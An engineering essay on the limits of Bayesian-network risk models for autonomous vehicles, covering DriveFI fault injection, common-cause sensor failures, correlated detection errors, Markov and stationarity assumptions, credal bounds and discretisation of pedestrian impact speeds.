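On a straight road, a car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a stops in v²/(2a). *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses this formula with a = 6.5 m/s², plus a margin of 1.5 m, to judge whether a car in a simulated collision had enough room to stop. At that rate, a car travelling at 15 m/s needs 17.3 m. Suppose it should be braking for a pedestrian, but a fault makes it accelerate at 3 m/s² for a single camera frame, which lasts 0.133 seconds at 7.5 frames a second:

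| | Pedestrian 40 m ahead | Pedestrian 20 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| δ before the fault | 22.7 m | 2.7 m |
| δ after one faulty frame | 19.7 m | −0.3 m |

The fault reduces the car's safety potential by 3 m in both cases, but it prevents the car from stopping in time only at 20 m.

δ can be negative even when no collision is coming. DriveFI sets d_safe to the distance to the nearest object in the vehicle's path, so it treats a moving car in front as stationary. At a motorway speed of 33.5 m/s, stopping at 6.5 m/s² takes 86 m. A car two seconds behind another has only 67 m, so its δ is −19 m even if both cars are cruising steadily.

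### How DriveFI predicts the effect of a fault

*Fault injection* means deliberately corrupting a value in a system to see what happens. DriveFI does this in simulation, before the software goes on the road. Its main experiment used 41 types of fault, each of which gives one output of a software module a wrong value for one frame. For example, the throttle command jumps to its maximum, a speed reading doubles, or a pedestrian disappears from the list of obstacles. One simulated drive has 2,400 frames, so there are 98,400 possible tests per drive. DriveFI uses a dynamic Bayesian network to decide which of them to run:

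1. **Draw the network.** Jha and colleagues copied the arrows from the flow of data in the driving software. The software's picture of its surroundings affects the raw driving commands, which affect the smoothed commands for throttle, brake and steering, which affect the car's motion a moment later. The network covers three successive moments.
2. **Choose the distributions.** Each variable follows a bell curve whose mean is a weighted sum of its parents' values: P(x | parents) = N(w₁ × parent₁ + w₂ × parent₂ + …, σ), where σ is the spread.
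3. **Learn the weights.** The training data come from simulated drives with and without random faults. Normal drives are not enough, because some variables hardly change unless something goes wrong.
4. **Record a drive without faults.**
5. **Intervene.** For each frame and each fault f, DriveFI sets the corrupted variable to its faulty value, do(f). Variables that the fault can't affect keep their recorded values. The network then gives the most likely speed, heading and steering angle one step later.
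6. **Recalculate the stopping distance.** If δ was positive in the recording and is zero or negative after the fault, DriveFI labels the fault critical.

Researchers then simulate the critical faults one at a time to see whether they really cause trouble.

In the pedestrian example, suppose the network has learned that

next speed = speed + 0.4 × throttle − 0.87 × brake

with throttle and brake on a scale from 0 to 1. (These weights are invented.) In the recorded drive the car brakes fully, so its speed falls from 15 to 14.1 m/s. If a fault deletes the pedestrian and the planner responds with full throttle, the prediction is 15.4 m/s, as in the table. Because the fault is an intervention, the network doesn't take the full throttle as a sign that the road is clear.

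For the last step, DriveFI uses simple equations of motion:

dx/dt = v cos θ, dy/dt = v sin θ, dθ/dt = v tan φ / L

where x and y give the position, θ is the heading, φ is the steering angle and L is the distance between the front and rear wheels. It assumes that the car brakes at a fixed rate without turning the steering wheel any further, and works out numerically where it comes to rest.

These equations leave out skidding, tyre condition, weather and hills. On a surface that allows braking at only 2 m/s², a car travelling at 15 m/s needs 56 m to stop instead of 17 m, so a fault that leaves the car plenty of room to stop in the model could be fatal on ice. A sudden steering error could also make a real car spin, whereas the modelled car follows its front wheels around a tighter curve.

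### Which faults were critical

Jha and colleagues tested the network on Apollo 3.0, Baidu's driving software, in three simulated city drives. The network labelled 561 of the 295,200 possible faults critical. They simulated those 561 faults, and 460 (82%) caused a hazard, which they defined as the car coming within 1 m of an obstacle ahead or straying more than 0.8 m from the centre of the lane. All 460 belonged to 68 of the 7,200 frames.

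One of the drives had no critical faults because the other vehicles stayed in other lanes. In the other drives, the critical frames occurred when the software first detected a pedestrian or when the car began to brake. In one drive, bends were also dangerous when there was no vehicle ahead, because the car had nothing to follow if it lost a lane marking. Faults in the throttle command made up 24% of the critical faults. More than half of the fault types were never critical. These included errors in the camera's classification of objects, which were probably harmless because the software also uses lidar.

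Jha and colleagues describe 95% of the hazards as accidents involving a pedestrian. The median closest distance between the car and an obstacle was 0.32 m in these simulations, compared with 11.19 m in fault-free drives, so some of the reported accidents may have been stops just short of the pedestrian. Expected harm can't be calculated from these results without impact speeds.

The results provide a number that a fault tree lacks, the probability that a fault causes a hazard. If all 41 fault types are equally likely and occur at random moments in these drives, that probability is at least 460 / 295,200, or 0.16%. A component that produced such faults at a rate of 1,000 FIT would then cause hazards at 1.6 FIT or more. The true figure for a city would depend on how often cars there meet pedestrians, and three drives are too few to estimate that.

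### The comparison with random testing

About 5,000 random fault injections over several weeks produced no hazards. The software recovers well from brief errors because it recalculates its commands several times a second, smooths them, and brakes if a burst of throttle has made the car go too fast. Without the network's help, the researchers produced hazards only with faults that lasted many frames, such as full throttle for 30 frames in a row.

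However, the two sets of tests are not directly comparable. If the 5,000 injections had been a random sample of the same 295,200 faults, about eight should have caused hazards, and the chance of seeing none would have been below one in 2,000. In 2,400 of the random tests, the researchers instead flipped bits in a graphics chip running NVIDIA's own software on simulated motorways, a setup for which they report no results from the network.

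Jha and colleagues also say that the network made the search 3,690 times faster. Running all 98,400 tests for one drive, at 9 minutes each, would take 615 days, while the network selected its critical faults in under 4 hours. But the simulations needed to confirm those faults took another 54 hours:

| Exhaustive search | Time for DriveFI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| One drive, 615 days | Selection only, 4 hours | 3,690 |
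| One drive, 615 days | Selection and simulation, 58 hours | about 250 |
| Three drives, 1,845 days | Selection and simulation, 58 hours | about 760 |

The last row is the fairest comparison if the 58 hours cover all three drives, as the 561 faults do. Elsewhere, the paper gives 272 days for the exhaustive search of one drive, which would lower the middle figure to about 110. These figures all exclude training, which takes another 123 hours at 20 runs for each fault type, the minimum that Jha and colleagues mention. A developer wouldn't have to repeat the training for every drive. A realistic speed-up is therefore in the hundreds, which is still very useful.

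### Dangerous faults that the network may have missed

The 82% success rate measures how often the network was right when it called a fault critical. The researchers didn't simulate the other 294,639 faults, so they couldn't tell how many dangerous ones the network had called harmless.

Simulating a random sample of the supposedly harmless faults would give an estimate of how many were dangerous. If 3,000 simulations produced no hazards, the researchers could be 95% confident that the proportion was below 0.1%. That would still allow for almost 300 missed faults, compared with the 460 that DriveFI found. At 9 minutes each, these simulations would take 450 hours.

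DriveFI probably misses some dangerous faults because it uses only the most likely next state and ignores the spread around it. If the predicted δ is 0.5 m with a standard deviation of 1 m, there is a 31% chance that the car can't stop in time, yet DriveFI classifies the fault as harmless. A risk model should include that 31% probability, which the network could supply.

DriveFI also predicts only one step ahead and then assumes the car brakes as hard as its limit allows. Real software may not brake at all if it has stopped tracking a pedestrian ahead. In the Cruise collision, according to Koopman, the car stopped continuously tracking the pedestrian two seconds before contact, or 15 frames at DriveFI's rate. The investigators found no hardware or software failure. Corrupting a module's output can imitate such an error whatever its cause, but only if the injected fault lasts long enough.

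### Fault injection since DriveFI

Several tools newer than DriveFI (2019) choose their faults without a Bayesian network. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) flipped two bits in the neural network of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. They searched for the bits that would distort the planned path most and used simple rules to decide when to flip them. One rule triggers unwanted acceleration when the car is closing in on the vehicle ahead and is less than, say, 2.5 seconds behind it.

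| | Random moment | Moment chosen by rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random bits: car gets too close to the one ahead | 0.5% of runs | 0.5% |
| Chosen bits: car gets too close to the one ahead | 31% | 42% |
| Chosen bits: car hits the one ahead | 21.5% | 24.5% |

The choice of bits mattered far more than the timing. This doesn't contradict DriveFI, whose critical faults lasted only one frame. A flipped bit in a neural network stays flipped, so it is still there when a dangerous moment arrives. The "random" moments also came from a 20-second window in which the car was already approaching the vehicle ahead.

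Distance alone is a poor guide for choosing which moments to test. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) compares tests around moments of high forecast risk with tests around moments when the car was close to something. In one scenario, testing around 95 high-risk moments produced 39 collisions, while testing around 131 moments chosen by distance produced 8.

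Other tools use machine learning to produce the tests. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) describes an earlier system, DELFASE, which uses neural networks to pick critical faults from a predefined set, much as DriveFI picks from its 41 types. Yuan and Kurdahi instead trained a language model to write the test scenarios. They estimate that this cuts preparation time by a factor of 72, but the generated tests were somewhat too easy in the hardest case, when 10% of camera frames were missing. The car completed 62% of the overtaking manoeuvres in those tests, compared with 55% in the engineers' tests.

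Bayesian networks are still used to trace errors through perception, as in the work of Gansch and colleagues. Their example ends with the objects the software detects, so it would need something like DriveFI's motion model to show whether the car can still stop.

### Choosing a response to a malfunction

Some faults are easy to detect, such as those that make the software crash or freeze. This happened with 7.35% of the bit flips in the tests on NVIDIA's software, and Jha and colleagues expect backup systems to handle such failures. The vehicle must then carry on, slow down, pull over or stop in its lane, and a decision network can compare these options.

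Suppose that a car on a motorway detects a disagreement between its steering sensor and the backup sensor. Probably one of the sensors is wrong and the steering is sound, but with probability p the steering motor is failing. With invented losses:

| Response | Steering is sound | Steering is failing | Expected loss if p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 500 | 50 |
| Slow down | 2 | 100 | 11.8 |
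| Pull over | 4 | 60 | 9.6 |
| Stop in lane | 30 | 30 | 30 |

At p = 0.1 the car should pull over. More generally, it should carry on if p is below 0.005, slow down if p is between 0.005 and 0.048, pull over if it is between 0.048 and 0.46, and stop in its lane if it is above 0.46. Software that treats its diagnosis as certain, as Cruise's did, would only carry on or stop in its lane.

The losses depend on the road. On a quiet street, where a stationary car is in little danger, stopping in the lane might have a loss of 3 instead of 30. Stopping would then be the best response for any p above 0.01, and pulling over would never be worthwhile. In a full network, the losses would therefore have more parents, such as the traffic behind and whether there is a hard shoulder.

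In the Virginia Tech master's thesis *Functional Safety Assessment in Autonomous Vehicles*, Shastry (2018) uses decision networks to design responses to malfunctions in advance. ISO 26262 sets its safety levels partly by whether a driver could control the vehicle after a malfunction, which doesn't apply to a vehicle without a driver. Shastry replaces this criterion with a factor that depends on how quickly the vehicle must reach a safe state.

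Each possible reaction has a time T and a factor k, by which it multiplies the probability of harm. Risk is that probability times a severity from 1 to 4. In one example, the decision-making computer stops producing outputs on a steep, winding mountain road at over 40 mph. The probability of harm is 0.95 and the severity is 4, so the risk is 3.8. The reactions must bring it down to 0.8 within 100 milliseconds:

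| Reaction | T | k | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track the safety shoulder | 20 ms | 0.8 | 3.04 |
| Come to a safe stop | 100 ms | 0.2 | 0.76 |
| Compute new outputs every 50 ms | 50 ms | 0.4 | 1.52 |
| Reset the decision-making computer | 100 ms | 0.1 | 0.38 |
| Estimate outputs from the last known state | 200 ms | 0.9 | 3.42 |

Shastry chooses to track the shoulder and then stop. Together these reduce the risk to 0.61, but they take 120 milliseconds, which exceeds the thesis's time limit. Stopping or resetting alone would meet both the risk and time limits. The thesis also requires a minimum "measure of success", which it calculates from assumed probabilities. Shastry looks for a set of reactions that is good enough and leaves finding the best one to future work. Resetting would leave the least risk, but k = 0.1 presumably assumes that the computer restarts properly. A network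 with a separate node for a failed restart would show what happens to a car that is still on a mountain bend without steering commands.

The times are a bigger problem. Shastry says that T must include the time to complete the reaction, but a car travelling at 40 mph and braking at 6.5 m/s² takes 2.75 seconds and 25 m to stop. 100 milliseconds can only cover sending the command. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives more plausible limits for evasive manoeuvres. Steering around an obstacle is feasible only if the collision is at least 0.5 to 1.5 seconds away, depending on the situation.

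### The cost of stopping

Regulations require an AV that can no longer drive itself to perform a "minimal risk manoeuvre", which normally ends with the vehicle stopped. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list nearly 30 possible reasons for one, from sensor faults and lost radio contact to sudden ice and passengers who interfere. They find that the rules don't specify what to do about partial failures, where the choice between carrying on and slowing down matters most. An example is losing the backup power supply while the main one still works.

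*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a vehicle that stops without analysing its surroundings isn't performing a minimal risk manoeuvre. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which stopping caused problems for other people. In Austin in 2026, an AV reportedly stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle. In San Francisco in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time and blocked narrow streets in North Beach. An estimate of the loss from one stationary car would be too low in both cases, because it would leave out the patients waiting for help and the other cars stopping for the same reason.

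Developers need records of such stops to estimate these losses. The global rules for automated driving announced in June 2026 require manufacturers to monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road (UN News, 2026). But SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal the engineering society made that April for the draft rules, points out that the draft did not require a report when a vehicle completed its fallback manoeuvre but stopped in an unsafe place.

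## Errors from assuming independence

Removing the rain node from the first example, which has rain, a camera and a lidar, leaves no connection between the two sensors. Each sensor still misses a pedestrian with probability 0.019, so the calculated probability that both miss is 0.019 × 0.019 = 0.00036. The true probability is 0.00109, three times as high. The calculation is wrong even though its inputs are correct, because leaving out a variable amounts to claiming that it has no influence.

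A factor of three would not ruin most risk estimates. With more sensors, or better ones, the error grows enormously.

### Common causes and the beta factor

Suppose a vehicle has five redundant sensors, each of which fails within 10,000 hours with probability p = 6.4 × 10⁻⁵. (This is about the rate that Dai and Kantarci gave the five sensors under the AND gate of their fault tree.) If the sensors fail independently, the probability that all five fail is p⁵, or about 10⁻²¹. Now suppose that 1% of each sensor's failures come from a common cause that disables all five at once, such as a loss of power. The probability of losing all five is then at least 0.01 × 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ = 6.4 × 10⁻⁷, about 600 trillion times as high.

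Engineers call this the *beta-factor model*. β is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause common to the whole group, and

P(all n fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

In a Bayesian network, the common cause is an extra node with probability βp and an arrow to every sensor. With β = 0.01, the formula gives:

| Number of sensors | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
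| 2 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.44 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ | 6.40 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 5 | 1.1 × 10⁻²¹ | 6.40 × 10⁻⁷ |

Adding more sensors after the second reduces the risk by almost nothing, whereas a separate power supply that halved β would halve it. Correcting the independence assumption would barely change Dai and Kantarci's total collision probability of 0.001, which comes from other events, but the correction is decisive for a design whose safety depends on having several sensors.

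β is hard to know. For a bug in software that every sensor runs, it is close to 1. Possenti and colleagues single out software and calibration faults as cases where redundancy can break down. A software fault may freeze or delay the data before the vehicle combines them, and a calibration fault shifts the measured positions while each sensor still appears healthy. By contrast, direct sunlight can blind a camera and leave the radar's range measurements intact. The model also allows only causes that hit one sensor or all of them, so it can't represent fog that affects the camera and lidar but spares the radar.

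### How often sensors miss the same object

Hardware failures are too rare to show many coincidences, but perception errors are common enough to count. The detectors that Cao and colleagues compared missed more pedestrians together than independence would predict, and the same is true of objects in general. The last two columns below follow from their counts:

| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both, if independent | Correlation ρ |
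|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide:

ρ = (P(both) − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

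Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) show in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* that if two sensors have the same small error probability, the correlation ρ between their errors is roughly the probability that one errs given that the other has.

Assuming independence appears to cause only a mild error, a factor of 1.2 to 1.8 (the ratio of the fourth column to the fifth), because these detectors miss so many objects that the ratio can't get much larger. The number of objects that both sensors miss can't exceed the number that the better sensor misses, which limits the ratio over 50 m to 1.3.

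Better sensors can increase the relative error from assuming independence. Suppose engineers improve both sensors in the rain example so that each misses only one pedestrian in 10,000 in dry weather, but still one in ten in rain. Each sensor's overall miss probability falls from 0.019 to 0.0101, but the probability that both miss falls only from 0.00109 to 0.00100. This is now about ten times the product of their individual miss probabilities, up from about three times, because almost all the remaining misses occur in rain.

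Joint figures that include radar are harder to find. *TransCAR* (2023) reports that the radar in nuScenes, the dataset that Cao and colleagues used, missed 36% of cars and 78% of pedestrians, partly because it sits low on the vehicle and has a narrow vertical field of view. These rates limit how much the radar can help. If the camera and lidar detectors both miss the same 37.1% of pedestrians and the radar misses 78.2%, then all three miss at least 37.1 + 78.2 − 100 = 15.3%, assuming that the two papers' parts of the dataset are alike. Treating the radar's misses as independent of the other detectors' joint misses would give 29%.

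Camera and lidar detectors have partly different weaknesses. According to *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024), the performance of camera detectors depends more on a pedestrian's distance and apparent size, while that of lidar detectors depends more on the pedestrian's speed and other attributes. The camera detectors in the study differ little from one another in this respect, so a second camera detector would probably add less diversity than a lidar would.

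### Multiplying the error rates of separate channels

How much these coincidences matter depends on what developers want to prove. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), from the driving-technology company Mobileye, sets a target of at most one safety-critical sensing error per billion hours. Testing for that directly would take more than a billion hours of driving. The paper proposes three subsystems instead, engineered separately and based on different technologies, with a majority vote among them. It assumes that for any two subsystems

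P(both err) ≤ c × P(first errs) × P(second errs)

where c is a constant. There are three pairs of subsystems and two kinds of error: misses and "ghosts", which are dangers that aren't there. If each subsystem makes each kind of error with probability at most p, the vote goes wrong with probability at most 6cp². With c = 1, a p of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ meets the target, so about 100,000 hours of data would be enough to test each subsystem.

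Mobileye's later version has two channels, one with only cameras and one with only radar and lidar. Mobileye's *AV safety demands true redundancy* describes a separate development fleet for each. An article on MacSurfer calculates that if each channel errs less than once in 30,000 hours, both should err together no more than once in 30,000 × 30,000 hours, or about a billion. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* says that validation takes tens of thousands of hours of data, whereas a system that merges the sensor data early would need hundreds of millions, and would need them again after every software update.

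Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, worked out what happens when the errors are correlated. For two channels with the same small error probability p,

P(both err) ≈ ρp + p²

which has the same form as the beta-factor model. For two channels that each err once in 30,000 hours:

| Correlation ρ | Both err once in |
|---|---|
| 0 | 900 million hours |
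| 0.01 | 3 million hours |
| 0.25 | 120,000 hours |

Multiplying the probabilities is a good approximation only if the correlation ρ is no larger than p, which is about 0.00003 here. A correlation of 0.01 gives c ≈ 300 in Mobileye's condition.

Gottschalk and colleagues measured ρ for pairs of neural networks that classified handwritten letters or small photographs. It was above 0.7 when both networks learned from the same images. Training them on different images lowered it to 0.58 for letters and about 0.65 for photographs, while changing a network's design made almost no difference. Penalising shared errors during training brought ρ below 0.3, but accuracy on the letters fell from 91% to about 72%. Giving each network a different view of a three-dimensional digit, as a stand-in for different sensors, lowered the average correlation to about 0.25. These are toy problems, and Gottschalk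 and colleagues say the results don't carry over directly to cameras, lidar and radar.

Their other objection, which doesn't depend on the toy problems, is that developers have to show that ρ is low, and this takes about as much data as testing the whole system. If developers record 300 errors by the camera channel and the other channel errs in none of those cases, they can be 95% confident that ρ is below 1%. At one camera error per 30,000 hours, collecting those 300 errors takes 9 million hours and shows a joint error rate below one in 3 million hours. Driving the complete system for the same 9 million hours without an error would establish the same bound.

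According to Mobileye's paper, fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but the camera tends to miss objects, while the lidar may detect objects that aren't there because of particles in the air. If misses and false detections are separate kinds of error, both sensors can perform badly without making the same mistake. The false detections would also make the car drive slowly, so an unnecessary emergency stop would do less harm.

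This reply is right about some errors, but the weather tests described earlier show that lidar also misses real pedestrians in rain and fog. Cao and colleagues counted only misses, not ghost detections, and still found that the misses coincide. However, they tested research detectors on every labelled object, whereas Mobileye's argument is about safety-critical errors by subsystems built to be different.

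Separate development doesn't guarantee independence either. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), AI agents wrote versions of the same program, and the researchers ran them on a million inputs. At least two versions failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with the 115 inputs expected if failures were independent. Using different agents, models or programming languages did not automatically make the programs fail differently.

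A second channel is still useful. At ρ = 0.25 it removes three-quarters of the errors, and at ρ = 0.01 it removes 99%. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) adds that the vehicle can keep driving on one channel when the other is temporarily unavailable. But the evidence doesn't support calculating the combined error rate by squaring the rate for one channel.

### Noisy-OR tables and causes that combine

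A network can have all the right arrows and still assume too much independence inside a table. The noisy-OR gate, which engineers use to avoid filling in a full table, is an example. Its formula is easiest to understand when it gives the probability that the effect does *not* occur:

Suppose darkness alone makes a camera miss a pedestrian with probability 0.1, and so does rain alone. If there are no other causes, a noisy-OR gate gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19 for a dark and rainy night. If wet asphalt scatters the glare of headlights, the real figure might be 0.5. The gate cannot produce 0.5 from these two inputs, because its result is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, which is 0.2.

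Perception errors seem to break this rule often. Cao and colleagues found that distance and a low number of lidar points together made objects harder to detect by more than the sum of their separate effects. This interaction was stronger than the effect of the object's direction. The cracked lens that lets in rain is another case, since neither the crack nor the rain alone would put water inside the camera.

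A simple fix is to add the combination as a separate cause. Adding a "dark and rainy" cause with a probability of 0.38 raises the result to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.62 ≈ 0.5. This requires only one more number, but ten causes have 45 possible pairs, and someone has to know which of them matter.

### The Markov assumption

The predict and update steps for traffic rely on the *Markov assumption*, that the present state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. This assumption tends to fail for perception errors because a detector is likely to repeat its mistakes. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) considers it reasonable to assume that a detector errs consistently on very similar inputs, for instance when it sees the same object twice in identical surroundings. Berk and colleagues list causes that last a few seconds, such as a low sun,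 a gust of rain or an object that reflects poorly. They add that driver-assistance systems wait for several consistent measurement cycles before they react, so an error in a single cycle rarely matters and the dangerous errors are those that persist.

Take a camera that records 20 frames a second and misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames. After a miss, it misses the same person in the next frame with probability 0.9. At least two models fit these figures:

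- **Markov:** the probability of another miss is always 0.9, however long the misses have lasted.
- **Two kinds of pedestrian:** the camera misses 0.9% of pedestrians in every frame, perhaps because of dark clothing, and misses everyone else at random in 0.1% of frames.

| The camera misses the pedestrian for | Independent frames | Markov | Two kinds of pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 frame | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
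| 2 frames | 0.0001 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 1 second | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 0.0014 | 0.009 |
| 3 seconds | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 0.00002 | 0.009 |

An engineer who checks only pairs of neighbouring frames can't tell the last two columns apart, but they differ by a factor of 450 over 3 seconds, which is long enough for the vehicle to hit someone.

Adding a "hard to see" node that keeps its value from frame to frame puts the missing history into the state, so the Markov assumption holds again. The vehicle can't observe that node directly, so engineers have to learn its probabilities from long recordings of the same people.

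The planner in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* makes a new decision every tenth of a second, so it keeps adapting when its incomplete model of other drivers' reactions is wrong. This works when a car brakes unexpectedly and the sensors detect it, but it doesn't help when the sensors never detect a pedestrian.

### Fixed transition probabilities

A further assumption is that the probability table linking one moment to the next stays the same throughout a drive and from year to year. This assumption can fail even when the Markov assumption holds.

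Software updates can make a Bayesian network outdated. Jha and colleagues copied the arrows of DriveFI's network from the architecture of the driving software, so a redesign could make both the arrows and the learned weights obsolete. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* warns that even small changes in a system's architecture or functions can shift its behaviour so much that earlier data no longer represent it. The paper also finds no standard method for reusing earlier data after such changes.

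The choice makes a big difference. Suppose the old version made 20 errors in a million hours, and the new one has made 1 error in 10,000 hours:

| Weight given to the old data | Estimated errors per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|
| 100% | 21 / 1,010,000 hours = 2.1 |
| 10% | 3 / 110,000 hours = 2.7 |
| 0% | 1 / 10,000 hours = 10 |

The estimate of 10 is very uncertain because it is based on a single error, but the estimate of 2.1 reflects almost entirely software that the vehicle no longer runs.

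Traffic and weather also change. If drivers learn that AVs always give way, more of them will pull out in front, and last year's probability table for yielding will overestimate how often drivers yield. Berk and colleagues average a sensor's error rate over weather conditions, weighting each by how often it occurs. Their made-up region is sunny 65% of the time, cloudy 15%, rainy 15% and snowy 5%. If a sensor makes 1 error per 1,000 hours in sunny or cloudy weather, 10 in rain and 40 in snow (these rates are also invented), it averages 4.3 errors per 1,000 hours there. In a city with 5% rain and no snow, it would average 1.45. An engineer moving the network to that city only needs to update the weather frequencies if it has a weather node. Otherwise the engineer needs a new error rate, but the network contains no sign that the old one depended on the weather.

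### What the remedies cost

**Adding common-cause nodes** is the most direct remedy. A node for rain, power or a shared software library restores the missing dependence between the variables it affects, and engineers can see the assumptions behind it. But they have to think of the cause first, and each node requires new probabilities that are often hard to measure.

A single node for image difficulty may also not explain all of the correlation between two networks' errors. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted images into eight groups by how uncertain the two networks were, using uncertainty as a proxy for difficulty. If difficulty were the only common cause, and uncertainty measured it well, the errors within each group should have been nearly independent. For networks trained on different images, the correlation was still about 0.25 in the most uncertain group. It was close to 1 in the most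 confident group, so when both networks were confident, their errors were nearly always on the same images.

**Estimating the dependence from data** does not require identifying its causes. Berk and colleagues use a beta-binomial model, in which conditions at each moment set an error probability that all the sensors share, and the sensors then err independently at that probability. This is equivalent to giving the sensors' errors a single hidden parent, the difficulty of the conditions. The model needs only two parameters, the average error probability p and the correlation ρ between the sensors' errors.

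For three sensors with a majority vote and a correlation of ρ = 0.01 between their errors, the model gives the vote an error probability of about 0.03p, where p is each sensor's error probability and is much smaller than ρ. Berk and colleagues' target is one error in 10 million hours. A single sensor would need 19.2 million hours without an error to demonstrate this with 95% probability, but with the vote, each sensor would need only about 570,000 hours. This reduction supports their conclusion that testing is feasible when the dependence is weak. However, the calculation treats ρ as known, and the vote would make nearly ten times as many errors if ρ were 0.1.

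Labelled data are also expensive, because someone has to mark what was really there. Berk et al. (2018) propose estimating error rates by comparing redundant sensors with one another. If one sensor reports a pedestrian and two don't, at least one sensor is wrong. But if all three miss the pedestrian, the comparison doesn't reveal the error, and these shared errors matter most when studying failures with a common cause.

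**Credal networks** let engineers enter a range in a probability table when they don't know the exact probability. The network then returns a lower and an upper bound for each probability it computes.

In the rain example, suppose the engineers doubt that the two sensors are independent even when they know the weather. They add an arrow from camera miss to lidar miss. When the camera has missed the pedestrian, they put the probability that the lidar misses too at between 0.1 and 0.3 in rain, and between 0.01 and 0.1 in dry weather. The lower ends are the old values, which assumed independence. Writing q for the rainy probability and s for the dry one,

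P(both miss) = 0.1 × 0.1 × q + 0.9 × 0.01 × s = 0.01q + 0.009s

The result increases with both q and s, so the bounds are at the ends of the ranges:

- Lower bound: 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.009 × 0.01 = 0.00109
- Upper bound: 0.01 × 0.3 + 0.009 × 0.1 = 0.0039

Whatever the true values are, the design passes if the developer can accept a double miss in 0.5% of encounters and fails if the limit is 0.1%. If the limit is 0.2%, the engineers can't tell without more data. They should collect it in the rain, because q accounts for 0.002 of the 0.0028 difference between the bounds.

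The probability that it is raining after a double miss is 0.01q / (0.01q + 0.009s), which is lowest when q is at its minimum and s is at its maximum. This probability ranges from 0.53 to 0.97, whereas the original network gave 0.92. Finding the right combination of extremes is harder in a large network, which has far too many combinations to try one by one. Exact updating is NP-hard, as it is for ordinary Bayesian networks.

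Bounds can also fail to settle a decision. If the expected loss is between 3 and 9 for braking and between 5 and 40 for holding speed, the ranges overlap, and the vehicle needs an extra rule. It could choose the action with the lowest upper bound, here braking, but a vehicle that always follows this rule will often brake unnecessarily. The bounds are also reliable only if the input ranges are correct. If the lidar misses 60% of the pedestrians that the camera misses in rain, the true probability of a double miss is at least 0.006, well above the calculated upper bound.

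## Errors from dividing quantities and time into steps

A conditional probability table needs a finite list of values, but speed, distance and time vary continuously. Modellers usually divide such quantities into a few categories or steps, which is called *discretisation*. This simplifies the arithmetic, because updating the network then takes only sums. With continuous variables the sums become integrals, and *Nonuniform dynamic discretization in hybrid networks* (Kozlov and Koller, 2013; first presented in 1997) notes that exact solutions exist only for a restricted class of functions.

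The choice of categories can be fairly casual. For example, Mokhtari and Wagner say they arbitrarily gave the number of pedestrians, the day and the weather four values each.

### Two impact speeds in one category

If a network has a single category for impact speeds from 30 to 60 km/h, it predicts the same harm for a manoeuvre where the vehicle would hit a pedestrian at 32 km/h and one where it would hit them at 58 km/h.

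A published curve gives the real difference. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, analysed 202 crashes in which the front of a vehicle hit someone aged 16 or over. With the other variables at their sample averages, the probability of death at an impact speed of v km/h is

P(death) = 1 / (1 + e^(3.280 − 0.123(v − 42.79)))

This gives 1.0% at 32 km/h and 19.6% at 58 km/h. If impact speeds are spread evenly over the category, its table entry will be the average, 7.2%. Three narrower categories do much better:

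| Impact speed | Curve | One category, 30–60 km/h | Categories of 10 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 km/h | 1.0% | 7.2% | 1.5% |
| 58 km/h | 19.6% | 7.2% | 15.0% |

The error can reverse a decision. Suppose the slower manoeuvre has a 3% chance of hitting the pedestrian and the faster one 2%. With the wide category, the probability of a death is 0.2% for the slower manoeuvre and 0.14% for the faster one, so the vehicle chooses the faster one. The curve gives 0.03% and 0.39%, so the faster manoeuvre is actually about 13 times as likely to kill the pedestrian. With the 10 km/h categories, the vehicle correctly chooses the slower one.

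Boundaries between categories also create artificial jumps. Between 59 and 61 km/h the curve rises only from 22% to 26%, but if the next category runs from 60 to 90 km/h, its average is 63%. A small error that moves the predicted speed across the boundary can therefore multiply the predicted harm by nearly nine.

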